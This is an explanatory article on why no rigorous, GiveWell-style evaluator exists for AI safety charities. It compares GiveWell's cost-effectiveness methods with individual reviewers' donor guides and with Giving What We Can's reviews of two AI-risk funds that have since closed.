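# The lack of rigorous charity evaluators for AI safety organizations

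## What a charity evaluator does and why AI safety has none

A charity evaluator researches charities and publishes its recommendations and reasoning so that outsiders can check the work. A grantmaker decides which projects receive money, and often keeps much of its reasoning private. Donors to global health have had a large evaluator, GiveWell, since 2007. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems, has several grantmakers but no evaluator like GiveWell. Its donors rely on reviews by individuals, pooled funds that choose grants for them, or private advice.

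People in the field have asked about the gap for years, mostly on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given sum or career. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, posted in July 2023, Eevee (2023) asked about all work that aims mainly to protect the long-term future, a large part of which is AI safety. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked about AI safety alone, and wanted figures such as how far a $10 million donation would lower the risk of extinction. Michael Dickens, who writes on where to donate, replied that no such evaluator existed. Grantmakers and researchers answered in both threads, and their answers are the fullest account of why there is none. The answers are mostly informed opinion, and several come from people who work for the funders under discussion.

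### How GiveWell works

GiveWell's *How We Work* lists four criteria for a top charity: evidence that its program saves or improves lives, cost-effectiveness, room for more funding (whether the charity could put extra donations to use), and transparency. GiveWell looks for candidates in tax records, other foundations' grantees and referrals. It flags charities that run a promising type of program or publish an unusual amount about themselves, and holds open-ended conversations with them. It then examines the best candidates in depth, including by interviewing their staff and funders, and estimates whether the program meets GiveWell's current standard.

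A worked case shows what the estimate involves. Seasonal malaria chemoprevention means giving young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the rainy months when most infections occur. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) sets out the calculation for Burkina Faso. At $5.69 per child per year, a $1 million donation reaches about 176,000 children. Without the medicine, about 0.67% of them would die in a year from malaria and associated causes. Some 70% of those deaths fall in the malaria season, and the medicine cuts them by 79%. So the donation averts roughly

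176,000 × 0.0067 × 0.70 × 0.79 ≈ 650 deaths,

or one for about every $1,500.

To compare this with programs that do other kinds of good, GiveWell converts everything into one unit. Doubling a person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and averting the death of a child under five counts as 116. On that scale, averting child deaths alone makes the program 23 times as good as giving the same money away in cash. Adding deaths averted among older people and higher incomes in later life raises the figure to about 29. GiveWell then makes corrections. The largest removes 43% of the value to account for "funging", the chance that GiveWell's money merely replaces what another funder would have paid. The final estimate is 18 times cash. GiveWell publishes the spreadsheet, along with a range for most of the uncertain inputs. Varying child mortality alone across its range would put the final estimate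 anywhere from 8 to 25.

In its early years, GiveWell took many figures from a standard reference work on disease control instead of building its own models. In 2011, its staff examined one of those figures in detail and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell 2017). Since then, GiveWell has done its own analysis for each grant and published the details of those it recommends.

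The largest current example is the $276 million grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that GiveWell announced in August 2026. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. To test whether nets work there, the researchers compared child deaths in households near each other but on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. They also checked whether other funders would pay for the nets. The Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, gives no more than 10% of its malaria money to any one country, and GiveWell concluded that half of the 92 million nets would not otherwise reach anyone.

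Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, also reviews the evaluators whose advice it passes on. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* praised GiveWell's processes as "generally very strong" and found only minor problems in the substance of its cost-effectiveness models. It also noted how much the work relied on subjective judgement, especially in weighing saved lives against improved ones and in key inputs for deworming programs, and said reasonable people could reach different conclusions. *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* found that GiveWell had maintained its standard but should still justify its subjective inputs better. GiveWell warns that donors may disagree with its weights. A donor who does can find the number, change it and see how the result changes. Nobody offers AI safety donors anything comparable across the field.

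### Who funds AI safety

A handful of institutions supply most of the money for AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which gets most of its funds from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money chiefly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the S-Process, which turns several evaluators' judgements into grants. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes its own grants. EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which accepted donations from anyone. Its managers decided in 2026 to close it, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, whose scope largely overlaps. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of the company that makes ChatGPT, is a newer funder. It has put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech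 Zaremba in charge of a program on "AI resilience" (Fortune, 2026).

### Four conditions for useful evaluation

In the 2023 thread, a commenter named Jason suggested that charity evaluators work best under four conditions: the charities have a track record, their interventions are stable enough for a review to stay valid for several years, the field changes slowly, and the top charities have funding gaps that nobody else would fill. Jason thought all four were much less present in longtermist work. AI safety meets none of them well, though it falls further short on some than on others.

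AI safety organizations have short track records. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, wrote in Trazzi's thread that AI safety is more like early-stage venture investing, where backers speculate on unproven teams, than the stock market, where analysts have plenty of data. GiveWell has funded net campaigns through the Against Malaria Foundation since 2012 and can draw on hundreds of thousands of follow-up household surveys. An AI safety group that had operated for as long could show papers, trained researchers or laws it had worked on, but whether these reduced the risk of catastrophe would still be debatable.

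AI safety interventions also change over time, whereas a bed net distributed in 2027 does the same job as one distributed in 2012. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and before that at GiveWell, pointed out in the 2025 thread that a line of research such as mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network) can come into and go out of fashion within a few years. A policy group with ties to one political party may lose most of its expected value in a single election.

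Zabel wrote that GiveWell relies on studies that took longer to carry out than most of the AI safety field has existed. By Zabel's understanding, the 2016 malaria study by Cissé and colleagues took eight years from start to publication. ChatGPT was less than three years old when Zabel wrote. GiveWell can use older data because its field changes slowly. Its 2024 report on malaria medicine adjusted for drug resistance using data its staff had last reviewed in 2020, and GiveWell kept its recommendation. A review of AI safety groups with a gap that long would have missed the release of the systems those groups now study. An evaluator can still assess these groups, but it has to redo the work far more often, and each edition guides fewer donations before it is out of date.

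The condition about unfilled room for funding is the most open to dispute. Jason's impression in 2023 was that at least the top fifth of longtermist organizations would very likely get their money anyway, whereas global health charities could almost always use more at only slightly lower cost-effectiveness. If so, a small donor who follows a recommendation either replaces a large funder's dollar or ends up funding projects that better-informed funders have turned down (adverse selection). But Ozzie Gooen replied in the same thread that the old attitude of "we might as well fund everything" was already changing. GiveWell also faces this problem in global health. It puts the chance that another funder would step in for its malaria medicine grants at between 10% and 65%, depending on the place, and still recommends the program after discounting for it. An AI safety evaluator could apply the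 same discount, but it would depend on a few private funders to tell it their plans.

### Practical obstacles

Frequent, labor-intensive reviews need an audience large enough to fund them, and AI safety has few small donors. Gooen and Zabel both noted that the vast majority of longtermist money comes from very few funders, while GiveWell exists mainly for the many who give less. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* counts more than 35,000 donors, with $516 million coming from individuals and family foundations. The nearest equivalent in catastrophic risk was Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to anyone. It took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). GiveWell spent $23 million on operations that year, about 5% of the $427 million it directed to charities. The same percentage of the Longview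 fund's income would be about $80,000, perhaps one researcher's salary.

Some people give modest sums to AI safety outside the fund, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The lack of an evaluator may also be part of the reason donors are scarce. In the 2023 thread, nemeryxu gave this lack as one reason for not moving any donations to longtermist causes. It is unknown how many others feel the same.

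Capable evaluators are also scarce. Gooen guessed that few strong candidates wanted to start such an organization because capable people preferred to make grants at Open Philanthropy or work in the field directly. Chen agreed that the skill is rare. The evidence on funding is mixed. Joel Becker, who had taken early steps toward an evaluator, reported that a lack of interest from funders had blocked the work. But in the same thread, Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, said he wanted to fund such a project if the execution looked good, and invited applications. Chen offered to pay for new editions of the charity reviews that a pseudonymous writer, Larks, had published until 2021. Some money was therefore available in 2023 for a project of one or two people, and finding someone both able and willing to do the work looks harder than funding it.

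Part of the unwillingness is social. Gooen described longtermists as fairly friendly with one another and saw a shortage of candid evaluation. Chen wrote that impressions travel by word of mouth in such a close-knit field, and that it takes a thick skin to publish criticism of people one knows. The commenter zchuang pointed to Omega, an anonymous author or group that had published critiques of AI safety organizations, and thought that time and anonymity limited such work more than funding did. Emre Kaplan's answer, which he called somewhat "cynical", was that evaluators exist to challenge how a field gives its money, and effective altruists feel little need to challenge this field because they already run it.

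Open Philanthropy and Longview already analyse AI safety projects but have little reason to publish their evaluations. In Chen's view, they will get their funding either way, and publishing exposes them to criticism. Another commenter, Elizabeth, suspected that Open Philanthropy avoids small donations because it would then have to justify its choices to the public, though she said she had no inside information.

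Donors who give enough can get some of this analysis. A Longview staff member wrote in the 2025 thread that the organization advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Its researchers compare opportunities in technical research, field-building and policy, and they use cost-effectiveness estimates, though their method differs from GiveWell's. Longview sends the reports on its private funds directly to donors and does not publish them. Smaller donors could give to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, but according to a notice on its page, the fund is closing, after granting more than $3.5 million since August 2022. Longview's private advice comes closest to what Trazzi asked for, but outsiders cannot check it.

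### New donors from the AI companies

The audience for an evaluator may soon grow. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff 2026) estimates the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion, using May 2026 valuations. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, expects this to add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to intended giving. The Next Web traced the widely repeated figure of $40 billion a year to this essay and its assumption that the donors pay out 10% of the assets annually.

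Ransohoff calls the sum "directional napkin math", and it depends heavily on that assumption. At 5%, the minimum that *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* cites for a private foundation, the same assets would yield $18.5 billion. The essay adds that nobody knows whether founders and employees will honor pledges they made before their companies went public. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is even more skeptical and recalls similar excitement over the Giving Pledge and MacKenzie Scott's donations. The estimates also cover giving to all causes, not only AI safety. For example, the OpenAI Foundation has hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run grants in life sciences and health.

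Even a small share for AI safety would matter in a field where a public fund raised $1.5 million in a year. Employees who each decide where to give would be the small and mid-sized donors Zabel found missing in 2025, and many know the subject well enough to use a published analysis. Many will also be rich enough to get private advice, so demand for evaluation could rise steeply without anyone publishing more of it. If the new money fills the budgets of established organizations, the next donor will have to choose among young groups with almost no record. EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund, betting that a lot of money is coming and that the field has too few organizations to absorb it.

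## Reviews by individuals: Larks and Zvi Mowshowitz

From 2016 to 2021, an annual post by one person, Larks, was the nearest thing AI safety donors had to a charity evaluator. Larks, whose background is in institutional investment, read the research that AI safety organizations had produced that year and compared it with their spending. In 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog largely about AI, took up a similar task and published a list of nonprofits worth funding.

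### How Larks reviewed organizations

Larks likened the work to that of a securities analyst and compared each organization's research for the year with its budget, as a rough guide to cost-effectiveness. Larks also divided the organization's cash and pledged grants by its planned budget for the next year to see how many years it could keep going without raising more money, and used this as a guide to urgency. Larks was less sympathetic to charities that wanted much more than 18 months' spending in reserve.

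The 2021 entry on the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group founded in 2011, is typical. Larks summarized six of its publications: a primer on collective action problems in AI, a survey of projects trying to build human-level AI, three papers on the environment and nonhumans in AI ethics, and a statement on the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Larks knew of nothing else like the survey except the institute's own 2017 version, and thought the statement's link to global genocide was "a bit of a stretch". Then came the finances. The institute had spent $300,000 in 2020 and $415,000 in 2021, planned to spend $350,000 in 2022, and held about $600,000. So its reserves would last

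$600,000 ÷ $350,000 ≈ 1.7 years,

a little over the 18 months Larks considered reasonable.

The entry has no score or overall verdict. Larks drew conclusions by comparing similar organizations. In an earlier review from 2018, for example, Larks judged that the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did much the same kind of work. It was unclear which had produced more, but the institute had a far smaller budget, so Larks donated to it.

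Larks published these donation decisions in rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. In 2021, Larks chose the Long-Term Future Fund and named the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, as the probable runner-up. Larks explained that many of the organizations doing the best research were companies or already had plenty of money, and that others disclosed too little to evaluate.

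The choice was surprising because the same review criticized the fund for leaving about eight months of payouts (55 grants totaling some $3.5 million) off its website. But the managers had privately shared enough information to satisfy Larks. The fund was also by far the most popular answer when Larks asked organizations which group other than themselves they would most like to see funded. Larks acknowledged that this poll favored well-connected groups, and that some respondents might hope for grants from the fund.

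In one early review, Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and described the alternative as subjectively weighing each organization's productivity against its resources.

### What the method misses

Comparing a year's output with a year's budget measures average cost-effectiveness, but a donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar, which can be very different. In 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, had about $30 million in hand and planned to spend about $6 million the next year. However good its past work was, another $10,000 was unlikely to change what it did in 2022. Readers could identify cases like this from Larks's reserves figure, but it could not show what a group short of money would do with more.

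The method also favored groups that publish papers. Larks focused on papers partly because they are easier to measure than outreach, and partly from a belief that progress would come through persuading AI researchers. Larks thought policy outreach to the general public probably did more harm than good. The reviews offered little help to donors who disagreed. The 2021 entry for AI Safety Support, which coached people starting out in the field, briefly describes the group and its finances but lists no output. The method also favored older groups over new ones. Larks defended this by arguing that people who know a young organization well should fund it first.

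Secret research was even harder to evaluate. In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. Larks saw good reasons for secrecy, since some findings could help people build dangerous systems. But a donor who funds research nobody can read may be paying for nothing, and Larks stopped donating to MIRI after many years of giving.

Even where the papers were public, Larks had no common unit for adding up their value. Larks commented "excellent paper" on some, but did not estimate how many survey articles are worth one mathematical result, or how much either lowers the risk of catastrophe. GiveWell, by contrast, converts every benefit to a common scale.

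### Why Larks stopped

Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, announced the end of the reviews that August. They took a great deal of time, and Larks had accumulated many conflicts of interest. Large donors were also funding the field much better than when the reviews began. As a result, Larks thought a small donor had three options, and a review helped with none of them:

- Give to a large organization that the big funders support. The gift then mostly replaces their money, so it hardly matters which one the donor picks.
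- Give to a large organization that the big funders have rejected. In that case the donor is probably making a mistake.
- Give to a small organization that the big funders have not heard of. Larks probably would not know about it either.

The problem with donating to the supported organizations is funging, in which a large funder gives less because a small donor gave more. Suppose a research group needs $1 million and a large funder intends to cover whatever the group cannot raise elsewhere. If a small donor gives $10,000, the large funder gives $990,000, and the group still has $1 million. The donor has in effect given the large funder $10,000 to spend on something else. The money still does some good, but the donor's effort in choosing that group was wasted.

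Donors who choose among the rejected organizations face adverse selection, which can be strong. Suppose half of 100 applicants deserve funding and the large funder's staff judge 80% of each group correctly. They would reject 10 good applicants and 40 bad ones, so a small donor who picked at random among the rejects would have a one-in-five chance of finding a good one, down from one in two among all applicants. A careful review could improve those odds, but only if the reviewer noticed something that better-informed staff had missed.

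This argument assumes that funders reject organizations on their merits, but in late 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice group 80,000 Hours, reported that this was often untrue. Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it had stopped funding several whole categories of work. Todd listed many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, outreach to high school students, and organizations from the rationality community, a movement centered on the website LessWrong. Other organizations had trouble taking the foundation's money. Some think tanks outside the US, for example, did not want to appear influenced by an American organization.

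In the example above, if a funder refuses a category without examining it, half the applicants in that category are still good. Todd guessed that many of the affected groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. Todd, who had helped assess applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, estimated that these groups faced a bar there 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. These are one insider's estimates, and Todd expected new donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. But the estimates undermine the claim that a small donor who backs a rejected organization is probably wrong. A reviewer could also help by working out which of the excluded groups are good.

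Larks's argument also relied on funding that was less secure than it seemed. One of the two big funders Larks named was the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

### Mowshowitz and the S-Process

Mowshowitz has served three times as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, assessing applications, and gets much of the information for the list from that work. In 2021, Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) combines findings from the 2024 and 2025 rounds and adds some organizations that had applied to neither.

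In the fund's S-Process, each recommender draws curves showing how valuable different amounts of money would be to each applicant. There are 6 to 12 recommenders, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. They use curves because an organization's first $100,000 may keep it running, while its tenth $100,000 pays for something less important. An algorithm then turns everyone's curves into a set of grants. It favors projects with an enthusiastic champion, so an applicant that one recommender loves and the others ignore can beat one that they all mildly like. This helps unusual projects, but it can also make an organization's grants swing widely from year to year. The curves are also tricky to draw, and Mowshowitz ended up giving one group less than he intended after adjusting his to allow for matching funds.

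According to Mowshowitz, Jaan Tallinn set up the fund largely so that other people would make these decisions and he could talk to people without wondering whether they wanted a donation. The sums have become large. Longterm Wiki puts the 2025 round at $34.33 million, 86% of it for AI safety.

Mowshowitz sorts organizations by type of work, such as policy, advocacy for pausing AI, or mathematical research. Each entry gives the organization's focus and leader, and rates both its funding needs and his confidence that it is a good choice as high, medium or low. A "high" funding need means the organization could probably make good use of more than $2 million, and "low" means less than about $250,000 could cover its needs. Even a low confidence rating is meant as praise, since most organizations would not make the list.

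Mowshowitz lists the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank working on extreme risks from AI and biology, with a high funding need and low confidence. Mowshowitz notes that Britain has been willing to turn its attention to the most advanced AI models, but finds it hard to tell how much the think tank contributed to this. The philosopher Toby Ord and two government advisers have endorsed it, and a trusted, unnamed source with experience in the British government gave a good report of it. Mowshowitz's concerns are that its budget is large, many strong policy groups compete for the same money, and its proposals may be too moderate. Mowshowitz had also become less sure that Britain could influence other countries, but concludes that donors who believe in lobbying through Britain and do not mind a large budget should "go for it".

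The reasoning is clear enough for a donor to disagree with it, but donors cannot see much of the evidence. The entry for the Effective Institutions Project, which tries to influence important decisions about AI, is an extreme case. Mowshowitz credits it with helping to improve safety practices at a major AI company, based on information its staff asked to keep confidential. The entries for the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation also rely partly on private knowledge.

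Mowshowitz warns readers about most of these limits. He says recommenders have too little time to investigate every promising applicant, so they rely on rules of thumb. He advises anyone giving a sum that is large for them to do their own research, and tells small donors not to let the search for the best charity stop them from giving. He also urges donors to support people they know personally, because that avoids adverse selection. If others have not funded a project only because they have never heard of it, the lack of funding is not a bad sign.

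Mowshowitz departs from the usual focus on the marginal dollar by advising donors to reward good past work and accept some overfunding. He argues that if donors fund only what would otherwise collapse, charities have an incentive to put their best work at risk and spend their reserves on the rest. Larks, by contrast, preferred charities not to hold large reserves, because these freed them from having to convince donors of their value.

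There is no 2026 edition. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) explained on December 1 that there had been no time to update the list and gave a shorter account of current top picks instead.

### Comparing the two

Mowshowitz covers much more of the field than Larks did. Larks's reviews gave most space to research groups, and Larks shared draft entries for the 2021 edition with at least 22 organizations. Mowshowitz includes lobbyists, pollsters, YouTube video makers and a legal team for whistleblowers, but gives low priority to training programs and other field-building work.

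Neither reviewer gives a full account of bad work. Larks criticized individual papers but mostly followed what the 2021 review calls a "non-aggression convention" of not mentioning low-quality research. Mowshowitz leaves organizations that seem a poor use of further donations "silently not listed". The list also omits groups that asked not to appear and groups Mowshowitz does not know about, so readers cannot tell which omissions reflect a negative judgment. GiveWell has a similar gap for charities it never examines, but it publishes reports on many of those it considered and turned down.

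Mowshowitz is more open about conflicts of interest than Larks, who was perhaps less closely tied to the organizations reviewed, at least at first. By 2021, Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict with every organization reviewed. A commenter suggested labeling each conflict as mild or serious, but Larks replied that a separate ethical obligation ruled out even naming the organizations involved. Mowshowitz's conflicts are substantial, but Mowshowitz names them, so readers can at least discount the endorsements. The first charity listed is Balsa Research, which Mowshowitz founded to campaign on issues such as US shipping law. The second is Mowshowitz's own blog, with a note that it does not need the money. The top pick overall is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. Mowshowitz sits on the board of its former parent organization and has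 known its staff for years.

Larks's verdicts were easier to check than Mowshowitz's because most of the papers were public. Someone with the right training could read them and judge whether Larks had been fair, though few donors had the time, and Larks did not check most of the proofs either. Most of Mowshowitz's judgements concern whether a group has influence, and the best evidence for that is often private. His list is also long, which makes small errors harder to catch. For example, the entry for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch advocacy group, is labeled "medium" confidence, but its text says that Mowshowitz has lowered the rating to "low".

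### Michael Dickens's reviews

Michael Dickens, who told Trazzi that AI safety had no GiveWell, publishes a different sort of review, which mainly explains his own reasoning as a donor. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) put a probability on each of the main premises, so readers can see exactly which ones they disagree with. For instance, he gave a 95% probability that engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction, and 85% that nuclear war is a smaller extinction risk than AI.

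In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) chooses charities to further a narrower goal, a global ban on developing superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. Dickens prefers advocacy to technical research because fewer donors fund advocacy, and favors groups that openly prioritize preventing extinction. Dickens admits being "not qualified to evaluate AI policy orgs", but reviewed them anyway after finding no grantmaker trustworthy enough to defer to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund came closest, but it makes no recommendations for individual donors.

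The three reviewers' verdicts on MIRI show how much evaluations depend on worldview. Larks stopped donating to MIRI when its research became secret. By 2025 MIRI had turned mainly to campaigning for an international halt to AI development, and Dickens liked its approach to policy research better than any other group's. Mowshowitz expressed high confidence in it despite disagreeing with parts of its strategy, and advised readers to donate only if they shared its view of the problem. These verdicts come from different years and concern different work, so they do not contradict one another, but a donor could not average them into a single rating.

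Publishing the reasoning also lets readers correct it. Dickens's main donation in 2024 went to PauseAI US, which organizes protests, and a commenter on the 2024 post argued that giving to it did more harm than good. Dickens later examined the research on protests and found stronger evidence than expected that they work, though the strongest studies covered nationwide protests much larger than PauseAI's.

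### Evidence that reviews move money

GiveWell tracks the donations it influences, but nobody has done this for these reviews, so the only evidence is a few anecdotes. Asked in the 2023 EA Forum thread whether donors had acted on the reviews, Larks said that some had, and had sometimes mentioned it years later, but generally without saying how much they gave. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, though Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. Larks's reviews received many upvotes, but so did posts that took far less work, and Larks was never sure how many people the reviews helped.

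Readers valued the reviews. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for drawing conclusions about where to donate, which its author considered much harder than summarizing a year of research. When Larks stopped, the researcher Nuño Sempere suggested that the reviews could now do more good by changing the minds of large funders than by guiding small donors. Ozzie Gooen thought their total benefit might be higher than ever, because the field was much more active and there were many more decisions to make.

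The only figures for Mowshowitz come from Balsa, a charity he founded. Its fundraising letter, which he reprinted, reports that income rose from about $100,000 in a typical year to $280,000 in 2025. The letter does not explain the increase, and Mowshowitz's popular blog may help Balsa raise money even without his list.

Todd's 2024 post on funding gaps ended with a list of organizations to consider. One reader replied that the post had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could quickly donate more.

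## Giving What We Can's reviews of the funds

A donor without time to compare organizations can give to a fund, as Larks did in 2021, and let its managers choose. The donor then needs to know whether those managers choose well. In 2023, Giving What We Can reviewed two funds that supported AI safety work and recommended both. In 2026, both funds announced they were closing, which left Giving What We Can with no outside fund to recommend for AI safety.

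### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can relies on outside evaluators and grantmakers because there are too many charities for it to assess itself, with more than a million in the US alone. Until 2023 it chose among these evaluators and grantmakers partly by reputation, but since then its researchers have reviewed them directly. When they review a fund, they ask whether its staff find promising projects, weigh the right considerations and coordinate with other funders. They read a sample of past grants to assess the staff's judgement, but don't try to establish how much good each grant did. Giving What We Can uses the review to decide whether to recommend the fund and send it money from the Risks and Resilience Fund, its own pool for work on global catastrophic risks.

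Each review starts with a general list of questions, which the researchers use to request documents. They then identify the few questions whose answers would settle their decision. When reviewing an animal welfare fund, for example, they asked whether its system for grading applications tracked marginal cost-effectiveness. They show these questions to the fund's staff and sometimes change them in response. Then they gather evidence until they can justify a decision.

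Giving What We Can judges funds relative to the alternatives. It at first looked for evaluators that reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities, but external reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard if it were taken literally. In practice, Giving What We Can passes a fund if its researchers have evaluated nothing that looks clearly better. Some evaluators still fail. In 2023, for example, Giving What We Can declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations because the evaluator's process did not measure marginal cost-effectiveness well enough.

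### The review of Longview's fund

Michael Townsend led the review of the Emerging Challenges Fund. According to *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), the researchers had some private information on every grant the fund had made. For several grants, they could read almost the whole internal case for the grant. For the others, they saw only what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer considerations. They also read Longview's internal guidelines, an annotated list of its advisers, and some or all of the reasoning behind six of its other grants and investigations.

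Giving What We Can looked beyond the fund because Longview said it expected many of its grants to replace money that Longview or other funders would otherwise have given. The value of a donation would therefore depend partly on how well those funders used the money it freed up.

The report describes two grants without naming the recipients. One, from the fund itself, was for a technical project that another funder had referred to Longview. Longview's staff consulted two well-qualified independent advisers, collected references, considered what would happen without the grant, and made funding conditional on the first year's performance. Townsend looked for missing considerations and bad inferences and found no significant ones. But the subject was outside the reviewers' experience, so while they could say that the reasoning was logical and reasonably complete, they had to take most of the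 key premises on trust.

The other was an older Longview grant to an organization the reviewers knew. Longview had forecast the organization's progress, and public information showed that the organization had met or exceeded those forecasts. This is the report's best evidence that Longview's judgement is sound, but it covers only one grant, and an organization can hit its targets without making a catastrophe less likely. Townsend also noticed that Longview's assessment of the people involved contained nothing negative.

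Overall, Townsend was impressed by Longview's network and by how carefully its staff weighed the arguments for and against a grant. Townsend's main criticism was inconsistency. Some investigations were much less thorough than others, and at least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Staff ranked the available projects informally and funded the best, without a common measure of a grant's benefit or a fixed bar for funding. Townsend accepted that this might be sensible for a grantmaker that makes few grants and can compare them directly.

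The fund's public reports also left out the arguments against its grants, although almost all the internal files included them. Townsend attributed this largely to Giving What We Can, which had written the reports.

A more serious gap is that the reviewers saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then rejected. Much of a grantmaker's skill is deciding what to reject, and the review had almost no evidence of how well Longview does this.

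### The Long-Term Future Fund and the equal split

Giving What We Can found that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more funding. It wanted the managers to keep better records of their reasoning and to answer applicants faster, and it attributed both problems mainly to the fund's growth. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, the fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but a few applicants waited far longer. The author had no particular reason to think that the grants had become worse. Thin records are a bigger problem than slow replies for a review like this, because the reviewers judge a fund mostly by its written reasoning.

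Longview generally supported larger organizations, and its grants covered nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. The Long-Term Future Fund focused more on AI and made many small grants to individuals and new projects, which were less likely to find money elsewhere. Longview had better processes, but Townsend did not think this meant its grants were more cost-effective.

Giving What We Can found "no clear, justifiable reasons" to prefer giving an extra dollar to one fund over the other. Both could use more money, so it recommended both and split the Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. In June 2026, it allotted each about $69,000 and £38,000, plus a smaller sum in euros, according to Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*.

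The equal split reflects how little the reviewers could tell about the funds' marginal cost-effectiveness, rather than an estimate that the funds were equally good. A donor who cared only about AI had a clear reason not to split their donation equally, because part of Longview's half went to other risks.

### What a recommendation tells a donor

Giving What We Can spent only about ten researcher-days on each organization, and much of that went on planning, internal discussion and correspondence. The researchers had some experience of grantmaking in catastrophic risk but no deep expertise across the field, and they consulted outside reviewers only near the end. Longview had removed identifying details from some key considerations because they were sensitive.

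The researchers also had a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022 to meet much the same need as the Risks and Resilience Fund. It asked Longview to choose the grants, ran the fund's communications, and handed the fund over to Longview partway through the review. Townsend disclosed all this prominently, but the researchers were still judging a fund that their own organization had created.

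The hardest problem is that experts on catastrophic risk often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and more time would not have resolved that disagreement. A fund can follow a careful process and still support harmful work if it starts from a mistaken premise.

A recommendation therefore means that outsiders read files the public cannot see, looked for careless reasoning and found little. This gives donors some protection against a badly run fund, but they cannot learn from it how much a dollar reduces the risk of catastrophe, or whether any particular grant reduces it at all.

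Giving What We Can could test evaluators more thoroughly in global health. In 2025, it reviewed the Happier Lives Institute, which ranks charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing. The reviewers replaced assumptions in the institute's older model of the Against Malaria Foundation with ones from a newer evaluation by the institute. The foundation then looked roughly as cost-effective as the institute's top charities, and Giving What We Can gave this as one reason not to rely on the institute's recommendations yet. Longview had no common measure of benefit, so nobody could run a similar test on its grants.

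The standard of "no clearly better alternative" was also easy to meet in catastrophic risk, because Giving What We Can had reviewed only two funds in that area. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had another fund open to the public. Townsend hoped to review it in 2024, but Giving What We Can still listed it as unevaluated in 2026.

### Why both funds closed

In its 2025 round, Giving What We Can allowed about twenty researcher-days per organization and brought in subject experts earlier, but it reviewed only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute. Giving What We Can (2025) named both catastrophic-risk funds among its next priorities because it had last reviewed them in 2023. The funds closed before it could review them again, so donors had relied on the original verdicts for almost three years.

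Longview Philanthropy stopped accepting new donations to the fund and planned a last round of grants and a final report for late 2026. It explained that a public fund covering several causes needs "sustained time and attention", and that its own strength lies in advising major donors. The fund's income was small compared with the more than $50 million Longview directed in 2025. Longview referred donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which it had "not evaluated in depth" and which had been passing half its money to Longview.

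The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. Its managers mostly worked on AI safety in other roles and made grants part-time. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, thought this gave them better judgement than full-time grantmakers would have, but that a fund making so many small grants needed dedicated staff. Several managers had other work they considered more valuable. Other funders had also begun making similar grants.

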